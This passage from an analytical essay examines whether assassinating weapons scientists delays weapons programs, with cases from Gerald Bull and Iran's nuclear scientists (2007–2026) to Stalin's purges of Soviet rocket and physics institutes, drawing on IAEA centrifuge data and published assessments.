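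The effect of killing Bull depended on how far his work had spread. Iraqi gunners already had his long-range howitzers when he died, and factories in other countries could make them, so his death did not affect those weapons. But much of what he knew about the supergun was still with him and a small team. He was also harder to replace than an organizer such as Iran's Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whose staff could carry on under someone else.

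Saddam also seems to have been less committed to the gun than to the nuclear program. He gave the nuclear program more money and people after the 1981 raid, but Iraq seems to have made no comparable effort to save the gun project in the months between Bull's death and the invasion of Kuwait. Iraq had missiles that did much of the same job. With enough money, it might have hired other artillery engineers and started again, so its failure to do so may reflect a lack of interest in the gun as well as its dependence on Bull.

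## Covert killings of Iranian nuclear scientists, 2007 to 2020

Iran, like Iraq after 1981, relied mostly on its own scientists. Between January 2010 and January 2012, assassins killed four people connected with the nuclear program and wounded a fifth. In November 2020, another attack killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had organized Iran's weapons work. Iran's output of enriched uranium rose every year during the first campaign. The effect on weapons research is much harder to judge, because inspectors can count centrifuges but can't measure progress on a bomb design.

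### The victims

The first death on most lists may not have been a killing, and no published evidence settles the question. Ardeshir Hosseinpour, an expert on electromagnetism who reportedly worked at Iran's uranium conversion plant in Isfahan, died on January 15, 2007, but his death went unreported for six days. An Iranian news agency said that fumes from a faulty gas fire had suffocated him in his sleep. Stratfor, an American private intelligence company, cited people close to Israeli intelligence who said he had been a Mossad target and had died of radiation poisoning. Meir Amit, who had taken over Mossad during the campaign against the Germans in Egypt, called the claim baseless. In 2014 Hosseinpour's sister blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards, a branch of its armed forces, and said he had refused to help enrich uranium for weapons.

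The later cases were clearly murders. On January 12, 2010, a remote-controlled bomb on a parked motorcycle killed Masoud Ali-Mohammadi, a physicist at the University of Tehran, as he left for work. He specialized in quantum field theory, which has little direct use in building a bomb. His role in the program is unclear.

On November 29, 2010, motorcyclists attached bombs to the cars of two Shahid Beheshti University professors at almost the same time. Majid Shahriari, who studied how neutrons move through materials, a subject that matters for both reactors and bombs, was killed. Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani heard something hit his car, saw the motorcycle, stopped and told his wife to get out. He and his wife were hurt but survived. Within months, Abbasi-Davani was running the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, which operates the enrichment plants.

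On July 23, 2011, gunmen shot Darioush Rezaeinejad outside his home after he and his wife picked up their daughter from kindergarten. He was a postgraduate student in electrical engineering who had reportedly worked on high-voltage switches of the kind that fire a warhead's detonators. Early reports confused him with a physics professor who had a similar name. On January 11, 2012, a magnetic bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan in his car. He worked at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, reportedly on purchasing, and had the clearest connection to enrichment of any of the victims.

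Totals differ mainly because of the uncertain cases. Five scientists died in undisputed assassinations between 2010 and 2020, or six including Hosseinpour. Tobey, writing before Ahmadi Roshan's death, counted four deaths and one attempt since 2007. Hecker and Milani, in *Stop killing Iranian nuclear scientists*, counted at least five targets of assassination attempts. Adding Hosseinpour and the attempt on Abbasi-Davani to the five undisputed deaths makes seven, so a total of ten would have to include bystanders, other failed attacks or deaths that few people attribute to assassins.

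### Who was responsible

Most outside observers blame Israel, which neither confirmed nor denied a role in most of the attacks. Iran also accused the United States and Britain, and both denied involvement. An Israeli intelligence source told the German magazine *Der Spiegel* that the shooting of Rezaeinejad was the first public operation under Mossad's new chief, Tamir Pardo. In a 2021 television interview, Yossi Cohen, who led Mossad when Fakhrizadeh was killed, came close to admitting Israel's responsibility for his death.

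Confessions made in Iranian custody are weaker evidence. Iran executed Majid Jamali Fashi in 2012 for killing Ali-Mohammadi, and Western intelligence officials reportedly confirmed that his confession to working for Mossad was genuine. But Maziyar Ebrahimi, whom Iranian media had also named as one of the killers, was later cleared and told the BBC that interrogators had tortured him into confessing.

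Israel reportedly ended the campaign in 2013 under pressure from the United States, which was trying to negotiate limits on Iran's nuclear work.

### Centrifuges and uranium, 2009 to 2015

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programs, counted the centrifuges at Natanz every few months. Most of the figures below come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2009) and its 2010, 2011 and 2013 editions. *Iran's Nuclear Potential before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2015) compiles the agency's counts for the other years. The 2012 production total comes from World Nuclear News' *Iran continues with enrichment program*, and the 2014 total is estimated from the average daily rate.

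The machines are IR-1s, Iran's first-generation centrifuges. Centrifuges spin uranium hexafluoride gas, and the last column gives the weight of that gas enriched to less than 5 percent.

| Autumn | IR-1s installed at Natanz | IR-1s in operating groups | Gas produced since 2007 (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 8,692 | 3,936 | 1,763 |
| 2010 | 8,426 | 4,816 | 3,183 |
| 2011 | about 8,000 | 6,208 | 4,922 |
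| 2012 | 10,414 | 9,156 | 7,611 |
| 2013 | 15,420 | about 8,800 | 10,357 |
| 2014 | 15,420 | about 9,000 | about 13,000 |
| 2015 | 11,308 | 0 | 16,142 |

Iran produced about 1,420 kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride in the year to autumn 2010, 1,740 in the next year and 2,690 in the year after that. Ahmadi Roshan died in that third year. Within six weeks, Iran had 8,808 centrifuges in operating groups, up from 6,208 the previous November. Production might have grown faster if he had lived, but his death did not cause a visible pause.

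Iran also began enriching uranium to 20 percent in February 2010, less than a month after Ali-Mohammadi's death. Iran said it needed the material to fuel a research reactor in Tehran, and talks on a foreign supply had stalled the previous autumn, so the move doesn't look like retaliation. By November 2013 it had made about 410 kilograms of this enriched uranium gas. It had also installed 2,710 centrifuges at Fordow, a plant under a mountain near Qom that it had started building before the killings. Iran told the IAEA that it wanted a plant that could keep enriching if someone attacked Natanz.

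### What did slow enrichment

The clearest setback at Natanz came from Stuxnet, malicious software that made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while their operators saw normal readings. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The number of IR-1 centrifuges in operating groups fell from 4,920 in June 2009 to 3,772 at the end of January 2010, and the Institute for Science and International Security (2011) considers Stuxnet the likely cause.

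This decline began months before Ali-Mohammadi's death, so his killing cannot explain it. On November 16, 2010, inspectors found no centrifuges enriching, but Iran reported 28 groups running again six days later. Shahriari was killed the following week. Someone comparing only the dates of the killings with the yearly totals could easily credit the assassins with a slowdown that Stuxnet had caused. Stuxnet's effect was also temporary, since Iran produced more uranium in the year to autumn 2010 than in the year before.

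Sanctions are harder to separate from the killings because they covered the whole period. They restricted imports of centrifuge materials and, from 2012, cut deeply into Iran's oil income. They may have slowed construction, since Iran never came close to filling the main hall at Natanz, which it had designed for about 25,000 centrifuges. But the number installed there rose by about 5,000 between November 2012 and August 2013, when sanctions were at their toughest. Iran also installed about 1,000 IR-2ms, a more advanced type, but did not use them to enrich uranium.

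Iran installed more than 1,800 IR-1 centrifuges at Natanz between May and August 2013 but only four between August and November, according to The Iran Primer's *UN Report*. Hassan Rouhani had become president in August after promising to seek a deal on sanctions. An interim agreement that November froze the program, and the full nuclear agreement followed in July 2015.

The 2015 agreement limited Iran to 5,060 operating centrifuges at Natanz and 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium gas. Iran's stock had reached the equivalent of 12,639.6 kilograms (The Iran Primer, 2015), so it had to give up nearly 98 percent. The last row of the table shows fewer installed centrifuges because Iran had begun making these cuts and had already removed 4,112 IR-1s. No centrifuges were operating on the date in that row because of an annual inventory. The IAEA (2016) confirmed that Iran was within both limits.

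Sanctions probably helped bring Iran to the negotiations, and defenders of the covert campaign could argue that the killings did too. The evidence for sanctions is stronger, because Iran demanded and got their removal in return for limits on its nuclear program. Those limits were reversible, since Iran stored most of its surplus centrifuges instead of destroying them.

### The weapons work nobody counted

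Centrifuge counts are a poor test of whether killing Shahriari and Rezaeinejad had any effect, because the two were more likely to have mattered to weaponization. The table would look the same whether Rezaeinejad's death set back work on detonators by two years or did nothing.

In 2010 the IAEA was still asking Iran about experiments with neutrons and the manufacture of parts for setting off high explosives. In 2011 it reported that Iran had pursued work relevant to a nuclear explosive until the end of 2003, under a structured program that analysts call the Amad Plan, and that some of this work might still be going on. In its final assessment, in December 2015, the agency reported no credible indications of such work after 2009, and if that is right, most of the killings came after the work they were supposed to stop.

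A loss of weapons experts could still matter if Iran later decided to build a bomb, because Iran would not have to wait long for the enriched uranium. Lincy and Milhollin estimated that the 9,000 centrifuges running in autumn 2015 could have produced enough for one bomb in 1.6 months from low-enriched uranium, or in 6.8 months from natural uranium. Turning the enriched gas into a finished metal core takes additional time, but the design team would have had little time to spare.

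That argument gets weaker with time, because the longer Iran postponed the decision, the more new people it could train. It had also kept the records of the Amad Plan, and in 2018 Mossad stole a large archive of them from a warehouse in Tehran. Tobey points out that an attacker has to predict whose skills a program will need for its next problem, and past importance is a poor guide to that.

### Removing an organizer

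Fakhrizadeh had run the Amad Plan and later founded and led the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research, known by its Persian initials SPND, which kept many of the same specialists employed. The US State Department reported in June 2020 that former members of the weapons program were still doing work under him that could be useful for a bomb. He was a physicist, but he was probably important because he kept a team together and got it money and protection.

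Mossad planned to kill Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in 2009 but called off the operation because it feared an ambush, according to *The New York Times*. On November 27, 2020, he was driving to his country house with his wife and a convoy of bodyguards when a machine gun on a parked truck opened fire. The newspaper reported that a Mossad team outside Iran operated the gun remotely, using software that corrected for the signal delay. Iranian officials had initially described a gunfight with several attackers.

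Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, thought nobody would have the skills to replace Fakhrizadeh at the same level. Tobey had doubted such claims years earlier, arguing that the US Army could very likely have found another forceful manager if General Groves had died during the Manhattan Project. SPND survived Fakhrizadeh's death, and Reza Mozaffarinia, who had previously run a defense ministry university, later led it. It is not publicly known whether he was as effective. Israel's decision to kill many more weapons specialists in June 2025 suggests that it did not think Fakhrizadeh's death had been enough.

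The effect on enrichment is much easier to see. On December 1, four days after the killing, Iran's parliament passed a bill to expand the program, and it became law the next day over the objections of Rouhani's government. The law required Iran to produce at least 120 kilograms of 20 percent enriched uranium a year and to install at least 1,000 IR-2ms within three months. It also ordered an end to the additional inspections Iran had accepted in 2015 unless Iran soon got sanctions relief.

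Iran resumed 20 percent enrichment at Fordow on January 4, 2021, and stopped allowing the additional inspections in February. Enriching uranium to 20 percent is most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb.

The law also had causes that predated Fakhrizadeh's death. President Trump had pulled the United States out of the 2015 agreement in 2018, and members of parliament had introduced the bill in August 2020. By that November, Iran's stock of enriched uranium was already about twelve times the agreed limit. The IAEA (2020) reported that Iran had started using its first full group of 174 IR-2ms in the main hall at Natanz on November 14, thirteen days before the killing. According to Crisis Group, the agency later counted six such groups, or 1,044 machines. The killing gave hard-liners a dead scientist to honor and made Rouhani's caution look weak, which probably turned a bill the government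 might have blocked into one it could not stop.

On April 11, 2021, an explosion cut the power at Natanz and damaged centrifuges, prompting Iran to begin enriching uranium to 60 percent within a week. The sabotage did not substantially reduce Iran's total number of IR-1 centrifuges, according to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran's Advanced Centrifuges* (2021) found that the number of advanced centrifuges was rising rapidly by December. By then Iran had nearly 18 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a level it had never reached before Fakhrizadeh was killed.

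### Russian designers since 2024

Ukraine may have started a similar campaign against Russia. In December 2024 Ukrainian media, citing unnamed intelligence sources, reported that Mikhail Shatsky had been shot dead near Moscow. Shatsky was a senior designer at a bureau that works on guidance for Russian cruise missiles. In April 2025 a car bomb in Bryansk killed Yevgeny Rytikov, a designer of electronic warfare equipment.

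Evidence of who ordered these attacks is limited, and nobody has published an estimate of their effect on Russian weapons production. Russia was already manufacturing the missiles that Shatsky had reportedly helped to modernize, so his death could slow future versions but would not stop production, just as Thiel's death at Peenemünde did not stop the V-2.

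## Mass killings of Iranian scientists in the wars of 2025 and 2026

In one night in June 2025, Israel killed more Iranian nuclear scientists than covert attacks had killed in the previous eighteen years. While hundreds of its jets attacked military targets and the enrichment plant at Natanz, a separate mission, Operation Narnia, killed nine senior scientists in their homes at almost the same moment. A tenth died a few hours later, according to Padovan's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?* The war lasted twelve days. Israel and the United States began a second war in February 2026, which was still unresolved in December.

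### How many scientists died in June 2025

Published counts range from nine to more than 30, mostly because the sources counted different things. Israel's military first announced nine names, then added Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber and Asghar Hashemitabar to make eleven. An Israeli ambassador claimed 14, and Padovan gives "at least 14", with some estimates near 20. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* lists 19, made up of the military's eleven and eight others whom Iranian media had named.

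The Institute found no evidence that any of the eight had worked for SPND, the defense research organization that Mohsen Fakhrizadeh founded, or for the earlier Amad Plan, but it found very little about them. Tahereh Taheri was Hashemitabar's wife, and he was apparently the target. Majid Tajan Jari, an AI researcher, died after a building opposite his home exploded. Mahdi Zakerian Amiri seems to be a specialist in international relations, but an Iranian government letter lists a 33-year-old AI engineer with almost the same name. Ali Bekai Karimi may be the same person as Ali Bakouei Ketrimi, one of the eleven, since their names are very close. Without these four the total is 15, which is consistent with the ambassador's figure, although he may have had other people in mind.

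*The Telegraph* gave the highest count, reporting in August 2025 that Israel had killed more than 30 researchers. The Bosnian newspaper Avaz relayed the figure without a list of names, and it may include people who worked on other subjects. Fakhrizadeh's son Hamed said in November 2026 that many of SPND's dead had worked on biology, lasers and other technologies, according to the Croatian broadcaster N1's *Sin ubijenog iranskog znanstvenika*. The safest count of people Israel set out to kill over nuclear weapons work is 11, and the largest of these totals that comes with names is 19.

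### Who the eleven were

The eleven men on the military's list were 60 years old on average, ranging from about 47 to 69. According to the Institute, nine had worked on the Amad Plan, all eleven had ties to SPND, and at least six had been senior managers there. Six were experts in explosives or in detonating them at many points at once. Four worked on the neutron source that starts the chain reaction, four on the instruments for measuring tests, and at least three on computer simulation. Some had more than one specialty. Only two had worked on centrifuges, and only on theory, so Israel was mainly attacking weaponization.

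Their ages can support either side of the argument about how much Iran lost. The Amad Plan's experiments mostly took place before 2004, so almost anyone who had taken part was over 40 by 2025, and Iran could not easily replace that experience. But these men had also had two decades to pass on what they knew, and several were close to retirement. Ten of the eleven held university posts, five of them at Shahid Beheshti University in Tehran. The eleven included Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, who had survived the attack on his car in 2010. The Institute thinks he and his former colleagues taught relevant subjects at universities partly to create a pool of recruits for secret work.

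The evidence about the eleven varies in quality. For the older men, it includes documents that Mossad stole from Iran's nuclear archive in 2018, among them a photograph of Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi at an Amad test. Amir Hossein Feghhi was about 25 when the Amad Plan ended, and the claim that he took part in it comes from unnamed Western officials who spoke to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on Iran. Iran denies that any of the men worked on weapons. Avaz reported that Seddighi Saber's brother said at a funeral for the victims that the scientists had done no military work and that IAEA inspectors had supervised their projects.

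Memoranda in the stolen archive contradict him about the program's leaders. Iran's government had ordered the Amad Plan to shrink, and in August and September 2003 the plan's technical committee met over eight days to decide how to hide the work without losing it. Tehranchi told the others that the number of staff would not fall. He and Masoud Ali-Mohammadi wanted the team to document everything it had done. Outsiders had been unsure what Ali-Mohammadi contributed, but the memoranda show that he attended the meetings where the program's leaders planned its future. Abbasi-Davani and Majid Shahriari also spoke at the meetings. By the end of June 2025, assassins or air strikes had killed all four men.

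### Why these killings were different

Killing the scientists one at a time would have warned the others. Padovan reports that Israeli intelligence had chosen ten of them by November 2024 and spent months tracking their addresses and routines. Mossad's earlier victims had mostly died in or near their cars on the way to work, so the scientists apparently thought they were safe at home.

Killing them together also meant they could not replace one another. When Shahriari died in November 2010, several of his collaborators were still alive. Abdolhamid Minouchehr and Ahmadreza Zolfaghari had written papers with him on how neutrons move through materials, and Feghhi had written others on related calculations. All three died in June 2025, as did Abbasi-Davani, who had worked with Shahriari on the neutron source. Akbar Motallebizadeh and Saeed Borji, who had published together on explosives, also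 died. Iran now has to rely more on their records and former students.

Israel attacked the records as well. Its strikes destroyed a copy of the nuclear archive, which was apparently in the basement of SPND's headquarters in Tehran. Nobody outside Iran knows whether the government has other copies. Israel also wrecked laboratories where staff had developed weapons components, and bombed Shahid Beheshti University and Imam Hossein University, which has ties to the Revolutionary Guards.

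Israel openly claimed the attacks and published the victims' names, which made it easier to threaten the surviving scientists. The Institute describes social media warnings that told a much larger group of scientists to expect death if they worked on nuclear weapons. Israel also offered rewards and safety to Iranians who informed on secret nuclear work, so a scientist who joined a weapons project would have to worry about being reported by colleagues as well as being killed by Israeli aircraft. The United States later added its own reward, and by November 2026 the State Department was offering $20 million and possible relocation for information about Iran's nuclear work, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

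Threats like these work only if scientists believe that obeying will keep them safe. A scientist who expects Israel to kill him for what he did in 2002, or might do in 2030, gains little by refusing to work on a bomb today. Israel's choice of targets in the second war made it harder for scientists to believe that obeying would keep them safe.

### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Hossein Jabal Amelian, the head of SPND. Salem and Shalev report in *Before winding down the war, US and Israel are determined to wipe* that another strike about a month later killed nine people in one building, including Ali Fouladvand, SPND's head of research. Most of the scientists Israel killed in 2025 were senior, but in 2026 it also targeted much more junior people.

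Mohammad Reza Kia, one of the scientists killed, had been a doctoral candidate in nuclear engineering at Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran from 2010 to 2017. Mourners carried his coffin through the mountain town of Asara in late March. Salem and Shalev, reporting on his death for CNN, found only a few research papers and an inactive social media page in his name. He may have had a secret job, but nothing public suggests that his death alone could have delayed a weapons program.

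An Israeli security source told CNN that the targets included scientists, libraries, archives, chemical laboratories "and also the ranks that could replace them". Killing possible successors might address the weakness of earlier campaigns, which left younger scientists alive to take over. But Iran has far more possible successors than weapons experts, and killing each one would destroy less knowledge. To keep the positions empty, an attacker would have to keep killing junior researchers for years, and most of them would never have worked on a bomb. CNN described the dead scientists as "countless" but named only a few, so it is hard to say how far Israel got.

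The strikes also hit specific university departments. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told Fox News in April that he and his colleagues had identified at least 11 weaponization-related sites that strikes had hit since 2024. They included SPND's headquarters, two sites for testing explosives and several research universities. Some universities were targets because they also help design Iran's missiles and drones, according to War on the Rocks.

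Fear of assassination has also affected how Iranians interpret other deaths. In June 2026 Ali Ehsanian, an Iranian AI researcher, died in Nice. Ben Ari (2026) reports in *Mystery surrounds the death in France of Iran's 'AI pionener'* that the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV blamed Mossad, although French authorities had not made the circumstances public. His death doesn't belong in a count of killings without evidence of how he died.

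### How Iran protected the survivors

Iran had tried to spread its expertise before the first war. In April 2025, two months before his death, Abbasi-Davani said that nuclear knowledge was spread across universities and research institutes throughout the country and did not depend on particular sites. Israeli experts told *The Telegraph* that Iran gave each key scientist at least one deputy and had its scientists work in groups of two or three. Israeli sources feared that survivors had already taken over the dead men's work at SPND on explosives, neutron physics and warhead design.

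After the June war, Iran moved most of the surviving scientists out of their homes. An Iranian official told the newspaper that they were living with their families in safe houses in Tehran or in villas on the northern coast. People with no connection to the nuclear program had taken over the classes of those who had taught at universities. A single unit of the Revolutionary Guards had protected the scientists before the war, but several agencies now shared the job. Officials asked the scientists whether they still trusted their bodyguards, and replaced the guards of those who said no.

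These precautions hamper a program even if nobody else dies. Experts in hiding cannot easily run experiments or talk to people outside their own small group, and they no longer train students, which could slow the preparation of the successors Iran needs. Secrecy also conflicts with redundancy, because when more people understand a design, each of them is easier to replace but it is more likely that one is an informant.

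Iran has also looked for traitors. In August 2025 it hanged Ruzbeh Vadi, a scientist who had worked at one of its most important nuclear sites, for allegedly giving Israel information that helped kill his colleagues during the June war. Iran has tortured people into falsely confessing to earlier killings, so his conviction is weak evidence of his guilt. If he was innocent, Israel's campaign led Iran to kill one of its own scientists and give the others a reason to fear the government.

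The protective measures did not save SPND's leaders. Jabal Amelian died in the first wave of strikes in 2026, about six months after *The Telegraph* described the safe houses, and Fouladvand died a few weeks later. It is not publicly known how many of the hidden scientists survived the second war. *The Telegraph* had obtained the names of more than 15 living scientists on an Israeli list of about 100.

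That list suggests the losses may have been proportionally larger than they look. If the number of people who mattered was closer to the 100 or so on the list than to 1,000, the eleven would be about a tenth of them, the same share as in Waldinger's estimate for German university departments. The comparison is rough, because nobody has published how Israel chose the people on the list, and a weapons program can draw staff from other places more easily than a university department can.

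### Estimates of the damage

The Institute considers the six killings before 2025 disruptive in the short term but manageable. It expects recovery from the June 2025 attacks to be far harder and slower. It argues mainly that in such a secretive program, probably only a few people knew the latest work and how all the parts fit together. That is plausible, but inferred from how secret programs usually operate. If the committee's 2003 instructions to document everything were still in force, Iran may have more on paper than the Institute assumes.

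One Iranian official said that hundreds of scientists could replace the dead, but the president of Shahid Beheshti University said the deaths had left a gap that would take time to fill. Lamson expects Iran to replace the managers and scientists, but he thinks their experience will be hard to replace and their successors may be too afraid to work willingly. He also told Fox News that the full impact remained unclear, because it is easier to see damage and death than to measure their effect on Iran's ability to build a bomb.

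Ephraim Asculai, who spent more than four decades at Israel's atomic energy commission, gave less weight to the loss of people. In November 2026 he told Israel National News that Iran still had "all the personnel required and all the knowledge", and most or all of the equipment. He thought the military damage might delay Iran by only another two or three years. Asculai praised the strikes, so he had no obvious motive to play down their results. Avner Vilan, a former senior Israeli security official, also said Iran had kept the technical expertise to continue, according to Ynet's *There's no single component that, if destroyed, would make Iran's nuclear program* (2026).

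Asculai and the Institute could both be mostly right, because they seem to describe different groups of people. Iran's mining, conversion and enrichment plants employed a large workforce, and most of it presumably survived. The Institute wrote about the small group that designed weapons, which lost many of its senior members. Neither has published evidence about how well the successors can do the work of those killed.

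Other estimates refer to the bombing or the program as a whole. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) collects the American and Israeli estimates from the weeks after the June war. Nicole Grajewski, a scholar of Iran's nuclear program at Sciences Po in Paris, gave CNN her estimate in April 2026.

| Who | When | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency | June 2025 | Perhaps a few months | Delay from the American strikes |
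| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | June 2025 | "Many years" | Delay from all the strikes |
| Pentagon | July 2025 | One to two years | Delay from the strikes |
| The Institute | After the June 2025 war | Far longer than after earlier killings | Recovery from the loss of weapons experts |
| Grajewski | April 2026 | One to two years | Time to weaponize if the war stopped |
| Asculai | November 2026 | Perhaps only two or three more years | Delay from the military damage |

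The only row about the scientists has no number, and none of the numbers in the table measures the effect of the killings alone. The lowest and highest estimates of the June damage came from agencies of allied governments in the same week. The Defense Intelligence Agency's figure came from a classified early assessment that leaked, while the Israeli commission was publicly assessing an operation its own government had just carried out. President Trump rejected the American estimate and insisted that the strikes had "obliterated" the program.

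Grajewski's estimate also depends on what kind of bomb Iran wants. She thinks Iran has enough uranium and knowledge for a simplified gun-type bomb, the kind the United States dropped on Hiroshima. Many of the eleven specialized in implosion, which a gun-type bomb does not use. A gun-type bomb needs much more uranium and is hard to fit on a missile, so it would be a poor substitute for the warhead they had been working on. But a government that only wanted to prove it had a bomb might not need to replace these scientists.

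Iran could also get help from abroad. Padovan reports that scientists connected to SPND made at least two secret visits to Russian military research institutes in 2024, looking for laser technology that would help them check a weapon design without a nuclear test. She expects Israel's campaign to push Iran toward such help, and thinks the setback will last years but not be permanent.

### Killings and bombs at the same time

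The effect of the killings depends on which part of the program was furthest behind, and Iran's schedules are secret. Suppose that before June 2025 Iran needed 6 months to prepare its uranium and 12 months to finish a bomb design. If the bombing raised the uranium work to 12 months and the killings raised the design work to 24, the killings would account for the entire delay, because the uranium would be ready a year before the design. Now suppose that both tasks had needed 6 months, and that the bombing raised the uranium work to 24 months while the killings raised the design work to 18. The killings would then have added nothing to the delay. In both cases Iran would be 24 months from a bomb, so no one could tell from that figure alone whether the killings had contributed to the delay.

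The uranium work was plausibly a bottleneck. The June strikes destroyed the plant at Isfahan that turned uranium gas into metal, the form a bomb requires. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, argued that without the plant, the location of Iran's enriched uranium hardly mattered. If replacing the plant takes longer than training new designers, the killings may have delayed Iran less than the Institute's assessment suggests. But a small hidden workshop might do the same job, and outsiders would probably not know about it.

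The killings and the bombing may also have increased each other's effect. A young physicist can learn from a dead colleague's papers and then from his own experiments, but the strikes also damaged the places where he would do those experiments. An experienced scientist could work in a makeshift laboratory much better than a beginner could. Together, the killings and the bombing might therefore have delayed weapons work by more than either would have alone, and it would make no sense to assign each a share of the delay.

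It is also unclear what the attacks delayed. Davenport notes that neither Israel nor the United States presented intelligence in June 2025 that Iran had decided to build a weapon, and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said his agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build one. If Iran was not building a bomb, the killings could only lengthen the time it would need to build one after deciding to. They may also have made that decision more likely. Sima Shine, a former head of Mossad's research division, told a conference in July 2026 that the dominant voices in Iran now regard nuclear weapons as a necessity. But the killing of Khamenei and months of bombing explain this at least as well as the loss of the scientists does.

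### Where things stood in December 2026

The heaviest fighting ended in April 2026, but the war continued. The United States blockaded Iranian ports after talks in Islamabad failed, and Iran kept the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers, effectively closed. A deal in June soon collapsed, and on July 11 Trump said the ceasefire was over (Holland and Alashray, 2026, *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*). On December 4 Iran's top security official, Mohsen Rezaei, called Iran's conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable. Trump said the same day that new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had formed a government (CBS News, *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*). Iran's surviving scientists therefore still had reason to stay in hiding.

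Inspectors had not returned to the bombed nuclear sites since June 2025. On November 13 Grossi reported that the IAEA could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched to as much as 60 percent, or of about 8,600 kilograms at lower levels. The agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of it. Reuters reported in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) that the agency was also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but never allowed it to inspect. Iran ruled out inspections of the damaged sites until the conflict ends, according to AFP's *‘Break the blockade’*.

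Most of the highly enriched uranium is probably still at Isfahan. With further enrichment it would be enough for about ten bombs. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported that American intelligence agencies believed Iranians could still reach the uranium through a narrow access point. The strikes had destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other known enrichment plants, but Vilan said some centrifuges had survived and Iran had built a new underground site too deep for conventional bunker-busting bombs.

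There was even less public evidence about the scientists. Even full access to the bombed plants would not show inspectors whether Iran had found capable replacements for the eleven. The political debate was easier to follow. In November Iran's Assembly of Experts, the body of clerics that chooses the supreme leader, said it had become an "inevitable necessity" to consider revising defense doctrine and leaving the treaty that bars Iran from having nuclear weapons. The Revolutionary Guards said they would begin preparations if the leadership changed its nuclear doctrine, and officials said the leadership had not yet made a final decision.

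## Weapons scientists purged by Stalin and in China's Cultural Revolution

Iran hanged one of its own nuclear scientists in 2025 for allegedly helping Israel. Stalin's police and Mao's followers purged far more of their own experts, yet the Soviet Union and China both went on to build hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles. These purges are easier to interpret than most assassinations because no foreign power was bombing Soviet or Chinese laboratories at the time, and because historians know some of the dates by which Chinese planners expected to finish their weapons projects.

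### The rocket institute in Moscow

In the 1930s most Soviet rocket research took place at one institute, RNII, which the government created in 1933 by merging two groups. Sergei Korolev's group in Moscow worked mainly on liquid-fuel rockets and wanted to build a piloted rocket plane. The Leningrad group had developed solid-fuel rockets that aircraft could fire. Ivan Kleimyonov directed the institute, and Georgy Langemak, an expert on solid fuel, was its chief engineer.

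Their patron in the army was Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky. Stalin had him shot in June 1937, and the police then went after people connected with him. They arrested Kleimyonov and Langemak on November 2 and shot them in January 1938. According to RussianSpaceWeb, a site on the history of Soviet spaceflight, both men had signed confessions, undoubtedly under torture, that accused Korolev and the engine designer Valentin Glushko of sabotage. The secret police told the institute's new managers to remove Korolev and Glushko from leading positions. On January 1, 1938, Korolev was demoted to senior engineer in a group whose new head had opposed his ideas about piloted rocket planes. Police arrested Glushko in March and Korolev on June 27.

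The institute lost its director, its chief engineer and its two best designers of liquid-fuel rockets in under eight months. The authorities sent Korolev to a labor camp in Kolyma, in the far northeast of Siberia, where he nearly died. They later brought him back to Moscow and made him work on weapons as a prisoner. He and Glushko remained prisoners until the summer of 1944.

Korolev's group was probably no longer ahead of the Germans by late 1937, though HistoryNet claims it had been years ahead in much of its work. Glushko's best engine produced about 175 kilograms of thrust, while the engine in the test rocket that Wernher von Braun's team launched that December produced about 1,500. Von Braun's rockets failed in flight, but he had a large new research center and an army willing to pay for more. Linda Hall Library suggests that the Soviet Union might have gained a considerable lead in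 rocketry without the purge, but it would probably not have had anything like the V-2 by 1944 even if Stalin had left the institute alone.

Some of the work continued without the people who had started it. Korolev's rocket glider made a piloted flight in February 1940, using an engine that a colleague had adapted, while Korolev was still a prisoner. The solid-fuel rockets were much more successful. Soviet fighters used them against Japanese aircraft in August 1939, and that month the institute completed the BM-13, a truck that could fire 16 larger rockets at ground targets. The army first used it in battle in July 1941, and soldiers named it the Katyusha.

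Work on the Katyusha survived the purge mainly because Langemak's group had solved the hardest problem, a propellant that burned evenly, before his arrest. The remaining task was to build a good launcher. The first trucks rocked when they fired, and the engineer V. N. Galkovsky fixed this by changing how the rails were mounted. Andrei Kostikov, who had denounced his superiors and taken over as chief engineer, received a high state honor for the weapon in 1941, and Kleimyonov and Langemak received the same honor in 1991.

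### Kharkov and the prison design bureaus

The Ukrainian Physico-Technical Institute in Kharkov was one of the best physics laboratories in the Soviet Union. In 1932 its staff split lithium nuclei with a proton beam, months after physicists in Cambridge first did it. In the autumn of 1937 the secret police shot three of its scientists, including Lev Shubnikov, who ran its low-temperature laboratory. Lev Landau, its leading theorist, had already moved to Moscow, where police arrested him in April 1938. They released him a year later because the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa vouched for him. Landau later did calculations for the Soviet hydrogen bomb and won a Nobel Prize.

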